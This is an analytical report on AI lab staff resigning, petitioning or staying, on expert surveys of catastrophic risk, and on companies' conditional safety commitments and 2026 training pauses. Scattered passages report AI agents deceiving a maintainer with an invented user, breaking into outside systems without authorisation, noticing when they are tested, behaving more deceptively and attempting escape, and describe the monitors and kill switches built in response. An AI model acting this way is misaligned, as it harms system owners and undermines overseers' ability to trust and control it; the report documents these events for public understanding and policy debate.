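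Two months later, three other researchers published a better version, YOLOv4, and many more versions have followed. Redmon's withdrawal did little or nothing to slow the technology, as the replaceability argument predicts, but it ended his own part in developing it, which was perhaps all he wanted. Hinton had made a similar choice in the 1980s, when he left an American university for Canada partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money.

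Paul Christiano took nearly the opposite course. At OpenAI he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that program scores highly. Christiano meant RLHF as an early step towards alignment, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

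Christiano defended the work in January 2023 in an online essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could make progress on harder problems. He accepted that the work had sped AI up somewhat but thought the effect was small, because companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good examples. He also argued that without RLHF people would have underestimated what the models could do, and would then have found out more suddenly. Bengio's case gives this last point some support, since ChatGPT was what alarmed him. Nobody can test the other claims, because they depend on what would have happened if ChatGPT had come later or worked less well.

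Christiano has since become one of the most alarmed people in the field. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he explained that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, so that each improvement would produce more and better AI researchers. He thought this could take from several months to several years. He believed the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to make the risk acceptable, and he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it chose to. Bethe gave a similar reason for working on the hydrogen bomb, though Christiano's role is to oversee safety, not to design the product.

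In the Hinton Lectures that November, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of his reasoning concerns his own invention, RLHF, which rewards a model for a high score rather than for actually helping. Models are learning to exploit the difference. He described a British government test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then invented another user to persuade a human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

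Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, somebody will have an AI able to overthrow a government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These estimates imply that such a system, once built, would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over, which fits his view that no single method now offers better than even odds of controlling one. He wants companies to stop work on better algorithms, at least until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

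His warning doesn't strictly contradict his defence of RLHF, because he argued only that the world would be no safer without it. But his estimates are one well-informed person's judgement, and they depend heavily on how fast automated AI research would go. He calls the existing evidence on that very uncertain.

### What surveys of researchers found

Famous scientists are a poor guide to what their field believes. The largest survey on these risks is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered it, about 15% of those invited. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different groups received different questions about the worst outcomes.

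| Respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19% |

The event in the bottom row is one way the event in the top row could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The answers are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large it is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at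 least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds also thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Severin Field looked for the source of the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Unfamiliarity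 with the arguments can't explain LeCun's view, because he has debated them in public for years.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither reveals much about what researchers do. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI should develop faster or slower. They did not have to explain why they stayed in the field, although more than a third of them put the chance of disaster at 10% or higher, the risk at which Hinton would refuse to board the bus.

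## AI company staff who petition, resign or stay, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have publicly explained why they continue the work or why they stopped. Some have resigned with warnings, and more than a thousand have signed a petition. A few senior people have said that AI might kill everyone and have continued to build it.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

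In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. The company had set up the team a year earlier to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Jan Leike, one of the two, thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other, Ilya Sutskever, left without criticising the company.

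Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. That August he told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, but was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that the company's lobbyists and communications staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

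In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. This gave them a financial reason to keep quiet, whereas security officers had silenced Rotblat with an order. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's earned equity.

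On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns openly, and to create a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for protection for anyone who went public after that process had failed.

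California later wrote part of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not extend to warnings in the press, so it probably doesn't protect an engineer who trains models and posts a warning online.

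### The July 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

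Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that the signers wanted the option to slow down later if needed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not promise to do anything themselves, such as refuse certain work or resign if their employer crossed a line. They also left open what the tools would be. One might be a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company is using to improve its models.

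The petition had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,171 on the next. By early September it had more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), Mark Chen (OpenAI's chief research officer), Jasjeet Sekhon (Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer) and Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition.

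The signers said they appealed to a government because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman hoped the petition would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. Companies that would each prefer a slower race may keep racing because each doubts that the others feel the same, and a public list of names can remove that doubt. He also wanted the companies to start designing the arrangements before any government became involved.

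Szilard's 1945 petition opposed what his employers were about to do, and officials held it against the people who signed. The staff of 2026 signed something their employers had endorsed, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they would give anything up. A bolder petition could have included a promise by each company to slow down if named competitors did the same. Several signers were senior enough to make such a promise. Competition law is one obstacle, and Amodei later wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

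### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly.

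Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he gave two main reasons for leaving. One was that models were becoming harder to monitor. They now detect when people are testing them and take it into account, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The other was the pressure to win, which he expected would make companies cut corners or skip steps in oversight, though he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also said "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing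 ahead.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up all his equity there, because employees own none of it until they have stayed six months. These were the ordinary terms, not a penalty for speaking. He criticised OpenAI just as harshly, although he still held equity in it and might have had a reason to attack its competitor. He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and such a ban would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity.

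Some critics claimed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks, or that he was a political operative. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected these attacks, although he considers the extinction warning absurd. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believe, but that other parts of the warning were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. This is a sensible reading of the posts, and colleagues soon confirmed Coxon's account of those beliefs.

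### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

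According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In an essay published a day earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

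Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be needed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit can help the leading company stay ahead. Still, letting evaluators report what they see inside Anthropic is a real concession, and few companies would offer it merely to look good.

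These replies are strong evidence that the fear is sincere and common among senior staff, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that many people at these companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how outsiders see AI, and that living among people who think alike distorts their forecasts. He concedes that they have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, often when he was wrong. But he expects smaller returns from automated research than they do, because human decisions and the models' weak creativity will slow it down.

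### Robinson and trial and error

A month after Coxon, David Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and he wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

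He objected to OpenAI's method more than to any missing rule. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security.

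One can accept Robinson's argument without believing that AI will cause human extinction. Trial and error has probably made chatbots safer than any amount of planning would have, but, as with LeCun's aircraft, it works only while failures are small enough to learn from. Robinson thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Outsiders can't easily check what he says about the company's culture, but the break-in at Hugging Face that he cites is public.

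He was one of many who left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety systems and ethics among the summer's departures, along with a former leader of the company's safety teams. These exits are not all protests, but a company that keeps losing the people who know its safety work best has a problem whatever their reasons for leaving.

### Is extinction a distraction?

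Some specialists outside the companies think the warnings distract from dangers people already know how to reduce. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" (*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). If the immediate risk is that agents enter systems they should not touch, better security may be the easier place to start. Dinaburg would not predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than security.

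In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the claim that extinction is near "absolutely preposterous". Marcus argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made real harms worse. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that biological disasters and attacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating.

These critics are right that keeping the test systems off the internet would have prevented most of the damage. Anthropic itself first attributed its models' break-ins to operational failures, because staff had mistakenly left the systems connected. After finding another case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations matter, because the connection caused harm only when the models used it to break in.

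Ordinary security may also become inadequate, because existing defences are designed for human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually find a way in.

There is little sign that fear of extinction has displaced the practical work. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and both security companies, had signed OpenAI's letter on collective cyberdefence before Coxon resigned. The two groups also share some goals, such as outside oversight and better containment, but they disagree about whether to ban improving models. Such a ban makes sense only if the danger is much larger than anything seen so far.

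### The case for leaving

In October Bengio appealed to the researchers he had trained and to those who built on his work. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat its less scrupulous rivals, because he thought none of them was prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to build. He asked those who put safety first to leave and join efforts such as LawZero, his own organisation.

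Leaving might help by depriving a company of skill or legitimacy, or by telling the public something it did not know. The evidence that it deprives companies of skill is poor. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, by Amodei's account, and could presumably replace one pretraining researcher within months. Many people who leave also take their skills to a competitor. Leike moved to Anthropic, and so did Schulman before he joined Thinking Machines. The main premise of the replaceability argument looks nearly true for technical jobs of this kind.

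It looks much less true for safety jobs at OpenAI, as the history of three teams in The Next Web shows.

| Team at OpenAI | Leader | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power | Sutskever and Leike | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both left |
| AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for advanced AI | Miles Brundage | It closed in October 2024 when he resigned |
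| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months and made him "chief futurist" |

In the first two cases, nobody replaced the team's leader, so when a safety researcher leaves, the job may disappear too. But the third team closed while its leader was still at the company, so staying does not reliably protect the work.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to test. Publishing a safety report with each launch makes a company look more responsible, and Robinson had led the writing of those reports. His work made the products safer if the company really took the care the reports describe, but otherwise it made them look safer than they were, and his resignation corrected that impression. Only people inside the company can tell which is closer to the truth, so a resignation is most useful to the public when it comes with specific reasons.

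Staff who left have achieved most by informing people. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms helped end them. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development.

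Someone thinking of resigning can't count on such a response. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a similar warning, and about a million people saw it. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against new data centres in the meantime. He adds that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. It is also unclear how much Coxon changed at the companies. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, but in it he took up the aims of the July petition and attributed his change of mind to other events.

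### The case for staying

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out the fullest argument for staying. Amodei holds that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says a careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt, and can compete on safety so that others have to match it, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

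He admits that this plan has a tension, because a company has the most influence on the others when it leads, but a strong leader also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz had written that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

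There is some evidence that insiders have influence. Since September, Anthropic has let outside evaluators work among its staff, and Amodei reports that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. OpenAI dropped a planned model after its own safety tests, and might have released it if it had lacked staff to run such tests or if executives had been unwilling to listen to them. The race between AI companies has continued. Nolan reports that in late August, while both companies were investigating break-ins by their models, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

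The fear of a less careful replacement is reasonable, since only unworried people would remain at a company if everyone who worries left. But nobody has explained how Anthropic's success would stop OpenAI or a Chinese company, and without that explanation, a rival's carelessness is no reason to hurry. Amodei avoids part of this problem by denying that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he faces the problem again when he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

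The size of the stakes can also make almost any job look worthwhile. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of 10% and thinks their work lowers it to 9.99% can claim to save about 800,000 lives on average. If the same work speeds up the race enough to raise the figure to 10.01%, it causes just as many deaths on average. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people can believe whichever result suits them. This also applies to people who resign, though they usually have less to gain from the answer.

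Coxon told TIME that many colleagues felt "almost resignation" and thought the best they could do was put their heads down and make their own part as safe as possible. An employer has little reason to listen to someone who has privately decided never to leave or object. Hubinger and Marks instead confirmed in public what an outsider could not have known. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" before he left for METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic. Jobs like that offer much of an insider's access without requiring anyone to build the models, but they are very rare.

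The staff's collective influence may not last. More than 1,300 people who threatened to leave together in 2026 could have disrupted every major company at once, even though each company could replace any one of them. If AI takes over more of the research, as the signers expect, the companies will need their staff less.

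## AI companies' promises to stop, and the pauses of 2026

An AI company can promise in advance to stop if it finds specified kinds of evidence of danger, so that stopping does not depend on which employees object at the time. Outsiders can also check whether the company keeps such a promise, which is called a conditional or "if-then" commitment. Several AI companies made these commitments from 2023 onwards. Anthropic withdrew the central part of its own in February 2026, but later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work.

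### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic (2023) published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic put its model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2. For level 3 it set out four things:

- A capability: access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. (Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would also put it at level 3.)
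- A test: Anthropic would check for the capability after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model, and every three months.
- A safeguard: before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail.
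- A promise to stop: if a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Anthropic wanted its tests to flag a model at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. A model that passed that point just after one test would have less than four times that much power by the next, which left some room to stop before it reached the dangerous level, at about six times.

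After a warning, Anthropic would investigate. If it decided the test had been too sensitive, it would write a new one and continue training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the level, executives would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could change the policy with its board's approval, so the promise depended on its good faith. In 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin, and it replaced the figure with a more general requirement. The policy said little about levels above 3, where the dangers would be greatest. Anthropic had promised to define the warning signs for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated level 3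 safeguards.

OpenAI adopted a similar scheme, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It separates "High" from "Critical" abilities and requires safeguards during development for a model with a Critical ability. Since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a promise that no government undertook to enforce. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

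### Anthropic withdraws its promise

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's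 own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong protections, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, because by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Competition underlay all these reasons. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions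 to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Ambiguous tests are a serious problem for any promise of this kind. But Anthropic wrote that it had applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, and it could have kept that rule. It gave the rule up because the next safeguards might have required it to stop, a much bigger sacrifice than adding a filter. Competition is a familiar argument for moving fast, and the argument works only if having Anthropic at the front makes other companies' models safer.

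In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by any AI company worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but in 2023 it expected most revisions to be small. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial rivalry is a much weaker reason for loosening it. The new wording is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for what competitors do.

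Anthropic defends the new version on the grounds that it requires the company to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of these reports. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks its competitors pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve. These changes help outsiders judge the risk. In April Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company is free to do that, and unlike the old promise, the statement doesn't let outsiders know when to expect a pause.

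### What the companies halted

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against outside systems, and both companies then halted parts of their work. The table also includes two later decisions to hold a model back. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets better at tasks by trial and error.

| When | Company | What it halted | What continued |
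|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs and tests |
| July and August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
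| Announced 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Work on a successor, released in November |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, by at least six weeks | Sales of existing models |

Each company made these decisions itself, without an order from a regulator. OpenAI's August pause came closest to carrying out a conditional commitment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had slowed down because of the July incident and because a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. After reaching that conclusion on 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided, since its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run. By 11 September, OpenAI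 had launched GPT-6 Astra.

Reports differ on how much training Anthropic paused. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) says the pause covered only the riskier training environments and that most of the work had resumed by the beginning of September. The article adds that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

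OpenAI's September pause followed another containment failure. During the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive.

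Anthropic's later delay, by contrast, did not follow a particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the announcement as a pause in general releases, but the other reports described a delay in training.

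### New controls and outside assessors

The new controls have lasted longer than the pauses. In August OpenAI introduced automatic monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. They are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is more than a company would need to use just to look careful.

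According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of any delay would therefore come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Anthropic built a system that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the response in those cases doesn't depend on someone deciding in time.

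OpenAI also began moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, proposes requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the run, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and OpenAI itself still judges the argument.

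Both companies have let outsiders examine some of this work. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations choose what to publish, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These embedded assessors can reveal that a company has ignored a danger, which outsiders could not do when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 or Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. However, they cannot order anyone to stop, and they work within limits the companies agreed to.

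### Changes of course or short interruptions

OpenAI's two dated pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. Nolan reported that the company began training a much more powerful model within two weeks of describing the August pause. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The companies changed how they train and test models, but they still aimed to build more powerful ones. The pauses were mostly interruptions while they repaired their safeguards.

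The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a change than the pauses. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product because of how the model behaved, at a time when a rival could have taken its customers. Anthropic's delay may matter more, since it affects the next generation of models and no accident forced it. But six weeks is short, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

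Anthropic announced both its summer pause and its November delay after it had dropped the promise to pause, so a company can evidently stop without a written promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that decides case by case can decline to stop without breaking its word.

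On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change of policy. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so the signers distrust Anthropic but do not agree on what it should do instead.

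Anthropic does not deny that it is building what it warns about, and defends doing so with Amodei's "race to the top" argument. OpenAI's simpler defence is that its stricter requirements are already slowing its releases. Both defences could be true while the risk still grows, because a company can become more careful each month and still build dangerous models faster than it learns to control them.

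### Why they have not slowed down together

The companies say they would prefer a joint slowdown. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which was also the aim of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need new safeguards before each step up. That would be a conditional commitment for the whole industry. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it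 imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Competition discourages companies from pausing first. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so a company that stops for six weeks can expect its rivals to release several. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Nolan observed that each was trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that customers left. Anthropic's October filing gives buyers of its shares almost no control, so they could not vote down a pause. But a pause could lead them to pay less for the shares, and Anthropic needs a great deal of money for computing.

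A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Companies may still pause individually, develop reasonable safety standards together and jointly lobby the government.

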